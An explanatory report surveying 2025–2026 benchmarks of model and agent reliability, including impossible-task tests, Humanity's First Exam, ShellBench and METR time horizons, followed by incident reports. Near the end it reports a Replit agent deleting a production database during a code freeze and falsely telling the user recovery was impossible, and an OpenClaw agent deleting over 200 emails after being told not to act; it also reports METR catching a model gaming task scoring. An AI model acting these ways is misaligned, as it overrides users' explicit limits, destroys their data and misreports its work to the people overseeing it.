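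*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on requests designed to make models fail. Its 1,145 requests ask for a plan or a calculation but depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water. A good answer points out the impossibility and doesn't supply the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this for 54.8% of the requests, GPT-5.5 for 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models for less than 30%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't show how often people encounter such failures, because they kept requests that a strong model had failed and rewrote those where it had noticed the impossibility.

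Their more useful finding is that a model can notice a problem and still not act on it. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised that the task was impossible in about 71% of the requests, but in 44% of the requests it recognised this and supplied the plan anyway. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were about 68% and 13.5%.

Wu and colleagues report that a short addition to the prompt removes much of the weakness, but Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt such remedies. In their tests, one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on questions with a hidden condition but did not improve its selectivity on the paired test. Of the 12 prompt-model combinations they had planned to compare, one showed an improvement. A model told to look for obstacles will report more of them, including some that aren't there, and a test containing only trap questions can't reveal these false alarms.

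### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a much broader test of easy questions. It gave 18 models 544 prompts, some with images. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. One prompt shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

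The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The exam can therefore measure both whether a model repeats its success on the same prompt and whether it also succeeds on a close variant.

Kelly and colleagues took their subjects from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, then wrote new questions so that models could not have seen them. Each seed question had to test a single skill. Reviewers also had to find it simple to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. Finally, at least one of five models from that spring, each given four attempts, had to fail it. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

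That last filter is looser than it sounds, since a question passed if at least one of 20 answers was wrong. A question that each of the five models answers correctly 98% of the time would have a one-in-three chance of passing.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model then answered each prompt six times, without web search, code or a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer). A Google model marked the answers. The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^4 to whole families of prompts. The model must be right on four attempts at each of the family's four prompts, which means 16 correct answers in a row.

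The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on family pass^4. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

### How the failures cluster

Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly. If it were equally accurate on every prompt, and its answers were independent, it would get all 16 prompts in a family right about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It actually did so for 92.4% of families, so its mistakes must be concentrated in relatively few of them.

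By a rough estimate from the published figures, all of Astra's mistakes fell in 11 to 15 families. Astra answered each of the 544 prompts six times and got about 72 of the 3,264 answers wrong. Its family score fell short of 100% by the equivalent of about ten families. Six runs contain 15 possible groups of four, and a single failure leaves only five groups without one, so by the usual method of calculation a family with even one wrong answer loses at least two thirds of its credit. The lost credit therefore comes from at most about 15 families. In each of the other 121 or more, Astra got all 24 answers right. If the same number of mistakes had fallen at random, only about 80 families would have had none.

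Astra therefore tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly rather than failing tasks at random. Asking it again is a poor way to check an answer, because if it miscounts the mugs once, it is fairly likely to miscount them again.

Kelly and colleagues instead emphasise the difference between family pass@4, on which all five leading models scored 100%, and family pass^4. They call this difference the Family Reliability Gap and interpret it as the difference between what a model can do and what it does consistently. The gap ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

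As Faisal describes it, though, a model earns the upper score if it solves a family at least once in 16 attempts. A model with only a one-in-four chance on each attempt would do so 99% of the time. Since the upper score is nearly 100% even for weak models, the gap is roughly 100% minus the family score, so it adds almost no information about what the models are capable of.

### How people do on the same questions

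Four people answered each seed, and Faisal reports that at least three of them were right on every seed in the final set. On average, the raters were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt.

So the best models made fewer mistakes than people did on questions chosen to be easy for people and awkward for machines. The choice of seeds even favours the people, because the exam excludes any question that two of the four raters got wrong. At least for Astra, this result counts against the argument from simple failures, according to which a system isn't AGI if it fails at easy things much more often than people do. A critic who wanted to apply that argument to Astra would need evidence from other easy tasks.

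The comparison between models and people is limited. Models answered both the seeds and the variants, but nobody has reported a family score for people. If human errors were independent, a person who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only 21% of the time, but people's errors surely cluster too. Some are slips that the person would correct on a second look, while others come from reading the question differently and would recur. The raters were also presumably less motivated than someone who needed to know how many mugs there were.

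### What could be skewing the exam

The exam doesn't show how often Astra fails at easy questions in general. It excluded any question that every model on the spring panel always got right, and most of the easy questions people ask are probably of that kind. The failure rate in ordinary use could therefore be well below 2.2%. It could also be higher for someone who mostly asks about photographs.

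Choosing seed questions because models failed them also exaggerates later progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* states that leading models have improved significantly on the exam over six months. Some of that gain would be expected even if the models had not improved, because a model that failed a question through one unlucky answer would probably do better on it the next time. Google is running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Adding those when it refreshes the set will lower scores even if no model has become worse.

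Google's results don't look like favouritism, though it sells some of the models it tested. Two OpenAI models, Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had the best single-answer scores, and Google's flagship came last among the leading five on families. The panel may even have put Google at a disadvantage. Two of the panel's five models were Google's and two were Anthropic's, so the filter was more likely to pick up weaknesses particular to Gemini and Claude than those particular to OpenAI's models. This might explain a little of OpenAI's lead.

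Using a Google model as the judge is probably a smaller problem, because marking an answer such as "4" takes little judgment. But automatic judges make strange mistakes. When Li and colleagues told a judge about the hidden condition in their questions, it marked nearly every right answer as wrong in the versions where the condition didn't apply. Outsiders can check the marking only on the 112 prompts that Google has made public. Google keeps the other 432 private, which stops developers from training on them.

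### Pictures and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' results. In Faisal's breakdown, 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23% came from miscounting objects. These shares depend partly on how many of the prompts contain images, so they don't measure how likely a model is to fail on a prompt with an image.

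Reasoning for longer before answering helps models much more with text and symbols than with images. This is probably because written reasoning lets a model see a text problem in a new form, as when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out DEEPSEEK, but doesn't give it a new view of a picture. If a model misreads a photograph, its further reasoning starts from the same misreading.

Users can often fix a slip in arithmetic or spelling by choosing a setting with more reasoning, so a viral screenshot from a fast, cheap setting may show a mistake that the same company's slower setting wouldn't make. More reasoning is less likely to fix a miscounted row of mugs.

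### Instructions a program can check

One category of Humanity's First Exam resembles the em dash complaint. Its 13 families contain 52 text prompts with strict bans or formatting rules, which a model can obey only by suppressing what it would naturally write. Kelly and colleagues chose these rules because models had trouble with them. If about 27% of Astra's 72 mistakes were non-visual, as in the overall results, it made about 19 such mistakes in the whole exam. Even if all of them fell in this category, Astra would have broken about 6% of these rules, and the true figure is presumably lower.

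Earlier tests of instruction following needed no judges because they used rules that a short program can check. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It has about 500 prompts and 25 kinds of rule, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. GPT-4 obeyed about 84% of the rules, but because some prompts have more than one rule, it obeyed every rule in only 77% of the prompts.

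A program can confirm that an essay has no commas but not that it is worth reading, so a model can score well with bad prose. IFEval's fixed list of 25 kinds of rule is a bigger weakness, because developers can train on exactly those kinds once the benchmark is popular. Pyatkin and colleagues tested for this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) with IFBench, which has 58 new kinds. Several leading models that did well on IFEval scored below 50%. Much of the earlier progress had evidently come from learning particular rules, which is probably also how developers got rid of the em dash.

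### Many rules, new wordings and long conversations

Real prompts often contain many rules, and a company's customer service assistant may have to follow dozens at once. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) tested a simplified version of this with a new benchmark, IFScale. Models had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. The strongest reasoning models of the time were almost perfect until the list was well past 100 words, while weaker models began to decline much earlier.

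Writing a report with 500 compulsory words is an artificial task, and including a word is easier than following most office rules. But the score is an average over rules, and a user usually wants all of them obeyed, so small lapses add up. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 test found a similar problem with a 2026 model and a more natural task. The STAR framework worked every time on its own but mostly failed inside a longer prompt. The team tested only one question and two long prompts, so they couldn't tell whether the length or the content caused the failures.

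Rewording prompts has a separate effect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong et al., 2025) tested models on several close variants of each IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model handled all of them. Across 46 models, scores fell by up to 61.8%. A family of questions in Humanity's First Exam works the same way, and the leading models of late 2026 pass this stricter kind of test much more often. The two tests use different questions, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the change is due to better models.

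Chatbots can also do worse when a user gives instructions over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the whole instruction at once.

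Over repeated runs of each conversation, the models' best runs were only about 15% worse than before, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled, so the loss was mainly one of reliability. Performance almost recovered when the user put all the pieces into a single message, which suggests that splitting the text up had not in itself made the task harder. The models tended to attempt a full answer before they had all the information, and then to build on that attempt even when later messages contradicted it.

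The practical remedy is to start a new conversation and put everything in the first message. This works for people who already know what they want, but many work that out by seeing a draft. The strongest models in the experiment, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from early 2025, so its figures can't be applied to Astra. Humanity's First Exam doesn't measure how Astra handles instructions spread over several messages, because each of its prompts is a single message.

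### Which simple instructions models now follow

The leading models of 2026 reliably follow one explicit rule about form when it is given in the same message as the task. Freeburg's zero counts for em dashes are one example. Li and colleagues provide a larger, incidental one. They told ten models to put "Answer: A" or "Answer: B" on the first line, and collected about 2,800 answers from each (100 scenarios in four versions, run seven times). Each model complied in between 99.3% and 100% of its answers. The worst model broke the format about 20 times, and a program can detect those cases and ask again.

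Whether a model followed the format did not predict the choice it made next. GPT-5.4 picked the laborious option in 31% of the cases where nothing required it. Models are noticeably less dependable when they have to work out from the situation whether a rule applies. For example, they are more likely to follow "Never use an em dash" than "use one only where a comma would confuse the reader".

Models are also less dependable at instructions that require looking closely at a picture. "Count the mugs without steam" is as clear as a ban on commas, but a model may fail at it every time, however the request is worded.

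The best controlled experiments on long lists of rules, and on corrections made partway through a conversation, are from 2025. Newer models probably do better at both, given Astra's results on single messages, but those results don't show by how much. A person who relies on a rule they gave twenty messages ago would do well to repeat it.

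## Tests of agents on everyday and long tasks

Each prompt in Google DeepMind's exam of easy questions needs only one reply, but an agent rebooking a flight has to complete many steps. It can get most of them right and still leave the customer with two tickets. Most agent benchmarks run each task once and report one score, which doesn't show whether the agent would succeed at the same task again. A few groups have run agents repeatedly on the same tasks, and their newest results are from November 2026.

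### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by six Princeton researchers, takes its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which a rare failure can kill people. It splits reliability into four dimensions and proposes twelve measures for them. Consistency means getting the same result each time a task is repeated, by similar steps and at a similar cost. Robustness means succeeding about as often when a user rewords the request, a tool stops responding or a database changes its date format. Predictability depends on whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual performance. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one about checking a caller's identity, and how much harm that could cause.

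The central measure of consistency looks only at success and failure. For each task it is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed, and a model's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. At an 80% success rate the score is (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36, so one failure in five runs costs nearly two thirds of the credit.

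The researchers ran each task five times, which slightly raises the score of an erratic agent. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and occasionally all five have the same result.

The researchers tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of *τ-bench*. The version of GAIA they used has 165 questions, and answering one may require an agent to browse the web, open a spreadsheet and run code. People typically get more than 90% of the questions right. In *τ-bench*, the agent serves a simulated customer. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the other 26.

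To measure robustness, the researchers reworded each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They introduced faults into a fifth of the tool calls and renamed fields in the data (for example, "flight_number" became "flightNumber"). After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used GPT-4o to judge from the records which rules the agent had broken.

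### What improved in two years

Accuracy rose a great deal over those two years of releases, but the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA, possibly because *τ-bench*'s customer service tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open questions about the web.

Newer models were clearly better calibrated, so when one reports 80% confidence, its accuracy is likely to be closer to 80% than an older model's would be. They also broke fewer rules, and most of the remaining violations involved wrong amounts, such as refunding a customer too much.

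Consistency hardly improved. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and they often failed tasks they had solved on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do a task.

Agents also didn't get consistently better at telling their successes from their failures. They improved on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this ability. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the user find the 30% that failed.

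In the robustness tests, many models did worse when a user merely reworded the request, though the latest models showed modest improvement. Oddly, most models coped well when tools failed or field names changed, which sounds like the harder test.

Part of the flat trend in consistency may come from the formula, which gives the top score to a task the agent fails every time. Suppose an old agent always completes the same 40 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest. Its successor still completes those 40 every time and completes the other 60 half the time. The successor is at least as good on every task, and its single-attempt score has risen from 40% to 70%, but its outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.4. One reason to score consistent failure highly is that users can plan around it once they have found it. For someone who only cares how often several attempts all succeed, pass^k is a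 better measure, and it never falls if the new agent is at least as good on every task.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used two benchmarks, with one harness for each. The *τ-bench* results come from only 26 tasks. Setting the temperature to zero, where models supported it, removed one source of variation, so agents run at a temperature chosen for accuracy may be less reliable than those tested. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results can't be applied directly to GPT-6 Astra.

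The Princeton researchers also argue that reliability needs its own measure, despite the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a model with 100% accuracy is consistent by definition. But agents are far from 100% on realistic tasks, and this is unlikely to change soon because developers keep writing harder tests. Below 100%, two models with equal accuracy can behave very differently. Of Models A and B, for example, one could fail on any task, while the other always failed the same five. The argument is logically sound, but its importance depends on how much models of equal accuracy differ in practice, and a newer benchmark has the data to check this.

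### ShellBench

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the sort of errands people give a personal assistant. They grouped more than 10 million anonymised requests from users who had agreed to share them, and wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers then turned scenarios into 100 tasks. A typical task has a 43-word request and a workspace of 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages. Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and some workspaces contain phishing emails.

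The test covered 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks at each of three levels of reasoning effort. One model couldn't run in one of the harnesses, so there were 53,100 runs in total. An automatic judge marked 90 of the tasks against lists of criteria, typically seven or eight per task, and a run passed only if it met every one. Ordinary code marked the other ten tasks.

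GPT-6 Astra came first, passing 62.5% of single attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, so the order of the top three means little. When Astra had three attempts at a task, at least one succeeded 75.1% of the time and all three succeeded 48.8% of the time. From these three figures it is possible to work out how often exactly one or two attempts succeeded:

| Successes in three attempts | Astra | If every task had the same 62.5% chance |
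|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra completed roughly half the tasks on all three attempts, a quarter on only some attempts and a quarter on none. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task and the attempts were independent, it would have completed about 95% of the tasks at least once and only 24% all three times.

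"Every time" here means three times out of three. If Astra has an 80% chance of completing a task, it will succeed in all three attempts about half the time, so it is less reliable on some tasks in the bottom row than its results suggest, and it has some chance of completing some tasks in the top row.

Based on the table, when Astra fails a task on its first attempt, at least one of the next two attempts succeeds only about a third of the time. If every task had the same chance of success, that figure would be 86%. A user can reasonably spend a couple of minutes trying again, but after three failures it makes more sense to change the request or do the job by hand.

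More reasoning effort doesn't help much either, at least for the strongest models. Astra passed 60.1% of attempts at its lowest setting and 64.3% at its highest. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, gained 19 points, while Gemini 4 Carbon lost four.

The results partly support the objection about capability. Once Astra had succeeded at a task, it succeeded on both of the other attempts 78% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 21.1% of single attempts, did so 36% of the time. Some of this difference is expected because a higher success rate makes repeated success more likely, but the stronger models were also clearly more dependable. The Princeton argument holds on a smaller scale. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed slightly more single attempts than Claude Opus 5.5 (47.4% against 47.0%) but passed all three attempts on fewer tasks (26.0% against 29.4%). That difference matters to someone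 choosing between the two, but for most of the 12 models, ranking by single attempts gives nearly the same order as ranking by all three.

Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, but on ShellBench the harness made little difference on average. Four of the five harnesses had mean scores within 0.2 points of each other, and the fifth, Claude Code, scored about two points lower. Individual combinations of model and harness varied more. For example, Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in the Pi harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

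### What counts as finishing a task

In one ShellBench task, the agent has to pick a restaurant for four people using 180 files. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows it has a private party that evening. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one. The user wants a short note with the recommendation, the restaurants that almost qualified, and the exact files the agent used to determine the budget and timing.

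Together, the models chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%) but passed in only 152 (29%). In 331 attempts, the only fault was that the note didn't name all the required files.

Both figures are fair. The four people would have had dinner either way, and most users would forgive a missing file name. But the user asked for the file names, and without them she would have to search the workspace herself to check the choice. Following this instruction also takes more judgment than avoiding em dashes, because the agent has to decide which files were decisive.

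Koc and colleagues rescored the runs without the criteria about naming sources and handling outdated information. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, so it still failed about a quarter of its attempts. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, doubled its pass rate from 18.8% to 38.4%. Dropping the outdated-information criteria seems too generous, because an assistant that relies on last year's timetable hasn't done the job.

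About half the criteria concern safety, which here means avoiding harmful or forbidden steps. Astra failed at least one safety criterion in 9.4% of its runs, the lowest rate of any model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 24.4%. In a task about freight charges, for example, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

Other safety failures are closer to omissions. In the 20 tasks intended for publication, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. Nearly 80% of attempts failed it, including any that never mentioned the pickup. An omission is enough to fail six of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in those tasks, so the 9.4% partly measures whether answers were complete. The benchmark doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do.

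### Who marked the work

GPT-6.1 Sol, which came third, was also the judge. It had also written the scenario descriptions, and the automated review of each task included trial runs by Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. There is no sign that Sol's judging favoured its own results, but ruling that out would require a second judge from another company.

Human annotators checked 278 of the judge's decisions on individual criteria and agreed with 89.9% of them. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, including just 10 of 17 fails on safety criteria. The annotators didn't grade whole submissions, so it is unknown whether the judge's errors raised or lowered the agents' overall scores. Wrong fails would make the agents look worse than they were, but a run must pass seven or eight criteria, so even a small share of wrong passes on each could let through many faulty runs.

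The judge was also inconsistent. When it marked the same 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, accepts that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. On some of the quarter of tasks that Astra "sometimes" completed, the judge may therefore have given different marks to work of similar quality.

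Several of the makers have an interest in the results. Koc is chief architect at the OpenClaw Foundation, whose harness was one of the five tested, and six of the authors help to maintain it. OpenClaw came first among the harnesses, but only by a hundredth of a point, and it fell to fourth when Koc and colleagues removed the two sets of criteria. The paper also reports that OpenClaw was the slowest harness and on average the most expensive. Another partner, Parsewave, makes training tasks for AI laboratories, so it benefits if agents appear to need more training. The strict grading would serve that interest, but the paper gives enough detail for readers to apply a looser standard.

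### OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks

Also in November 2026, OpenAI announced a benchmark of everyday tasks on which Astra scored 80%. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI built it by surveying about 4,000 people on what they wanted an assistant to do, then having about 100 users write tasks, supply the personal context and set the criteria for a good answer. These users had to show that they understood their subject. Someone proposing a financial planning task, for example, needed several years' experience of working with an adviser.

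Different grading methods could explain the gap between Astra's 80% on OpenAI's tasks and its 62.5% on ShellBench, even if the tasks are equally hard. Suppose an agent meets all eight of a task's criteria on 62.5% of its runs and six of them on the rest. It scores 62.5% if only runs that meet every criterion count, but about 91% if each run is graded by the share of criteria met.

HeadTopics doesn't specify whether OpenAI awards partial credit, but the published scores suggest that it does. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% on a meal plan for a parent with diabetes. A single pass-or-fail grade can't produce such scores, although an average over many runs could. If OpenAI does award partial credit, an 80% score could mean that Astra completes far fewer than four out of five errands and does most of the work on the rest.

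OpenAI also owns the model and the test, and laboratories use such tests to guide training. Comparing the model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 is more useful, since both were scored on the same benchmark. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, so the company's models improved a great deal in nine months by whatever standard it used.

Astra's results on other agent tests vary just as widely. According to Business Standard, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which uses business workflows with misleading records and company rules to follow, and where a program checks the final state of the data. Scores for "everyday tasks" or "office work" are hard to interpret without knowing what the tester required for a pass.

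### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon hasn't necessarily worked for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes an average of their successful times. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then runs an agent on each task six times, checks suspicious successes for cheating, and fits a curve of the form

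chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is a half. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/h)^b is a quarter. Both horizons thus come from one fitted curve, and a mistake in its slope affects the 80% horizon even if the 50% horizon is right.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If it had a constant hazard (the same risk of failure throughout every task), its 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes. GPT-5's 80% horizon is also shorter than a constant hazard would imply, but by less. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with 44 minutes under a constant hazard.

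METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of 6 October. The last two columns of the table show what the 80% horizon would be under a constant hazard and under the more flexible curve Ord discussed in February, using his estimate of 0.6 for its shape.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Constant hazard predicts | Flexible curve predicts |
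|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 min | 95 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 min | 114 min | 54 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 min | 232 min | 109 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 min | 124 min | 58 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 min | 110 min | 52 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 186 min | 336 min | 158 min |

The constant-hazard curve overestimates every model's performance. The flexible curve is much more accurate for five of the six models, but no better for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the estimate of 0.6 came from METR's data, this improvement is not independent evidence for the flexible curve.

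### Why the 80% horizon is so short

METR's individual runs suggest that the risk of failure varies widely among tasks of similar length, so Opus 4.5's 49 minutes probably doesn't mean a one-in-five risk on every 49-minute task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded on all six runs for only about one task in 64.

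Astra shows a similar pattern on ShellBench, even though the tasks are quite different and the model is a year newer. Agents do better on some tasks than on others of the same length, so length is only a rough guide to which tasks they can do. An agent fails some short tasks nearly every time, which shortens its 80% horizon. This variation among tasks of the same length could by itself explain why a constant hazard fits badly.

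The 80% horizon is a sensible guide for a user who gives an agent one unfamiliar job. But a firm that gives an agent the same kind of job every week can find out which jobs the agent does dependably, and some of those may be much longer than 49 minutes.

On the new tasks, the 80% horizon also grew, from 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 3.1 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview in April 2026. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly (21 to 105 minutes, and 1.6 to 6.7 hours), but the horizon very likely increased. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

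This is compatible with the Princeton finding that reliability barely improved, because the two groups measured different things. METR measures how long a task can be before an agent's success rate drops to 80%, and that length has increased. The Princeton group measured how mixed an agent's results are over a fixed set of tasks. As models improve, they sometimes complete tasks they used to fail every time, so their results can stay just as mixed. A newer agent is usually more dependable for a job of a given length, but people who keep giving their agents the hardest jobs that might work will still see erratic results.

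### The limits of METR's measurements

The estimates are imprecise even for models within the range of the test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from about 5 to 61 hours. The range was slightly wider when *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discussed it in April. METR's David Rein had warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR can find a model's upper limit only if the test includes hard tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

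The choice of tasks also matters a good deal. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon rose from 27 minutes on the old set of tasks to 49 minutes on the new one, while its 50% horizon hardly changed. The new tasks may not explain the whole difference, because METR (2026) had also moved to different software for running the tests and in March corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR re-estimated 14 models on the new set, and the old uncertainty ranges were wide enough to contain most of the new results.

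METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. The 17.4-hour figure for Mythos Preview is therefore better read as probably a long working day or more.

Agents can also cheat by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the work. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust. In a separate METR report published in May, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

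Even an 80% success rate is low for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. One broken task in 100 would account for every failure that a 99% threshold allows. METR expects that the 99% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the other two, but this is an extrapolation.

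The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions, can be scored by a program, and don't require talking to colleagues. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer unfamiliar with the project could do in that time, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

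Metavert's October list has no horizon for Astra or any other model released after Mythos Preview. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. In the rest of the title, they add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

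## Failures and audits of systems in use

AI systems in use act on people's real email and databases, while an agent that deletes the wrong file during a benchmark usually damages a copy made for the test. Case reports describe individual failures in detail and can prove that a failure is possible and how much harm it did. Like viral screenshots, they are selected for being striking, so they can't show how common a failure is. In an audit, auditors ask a product a set of questions and count the bad answers, which gives a failure rate for those questions and that version of the product.

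### Replit's assistant and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from requests in plain English. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), the agent also had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent deleted the production database, which held the live data, without showing him anything first.

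The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, and he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that Replit's rollback function had worked after all. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback covered database changes. The agent's false claim could have done more damage than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. NDTV reports that Lemkin also complained of fake data and fake reports.

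When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes, according to Tom's Hardware. Like ChatGPT's explanations of its em dashes, these answers are weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode, in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

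None of these measures makes the agent more obedient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent issues 500 commands a day and one in 10,000 wrongly deletes data. Over 12 days, the chance of at least one wrongful deletion is about 45%. Better training that cut the error rate tenfold would lower that chance to about 6%. If the agent can't reach the live database at all, the chance of losing live data this way is zero at either error rate, provided the separation itself works. Likewise, if software enforces a code freeze, the freeze no longer depends on the model obeying a sentence in its prompt every time.

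Separation adds the step of eventually moving the finished changes into the live system. But a person then has one decision to check instead of 500 commands a day.

### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an agent running in OpenClaw, one of the harnesses tested on ShellBench, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." (The better-known wording, "Confirm before acting", comes from her later post about the incident.) The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026).

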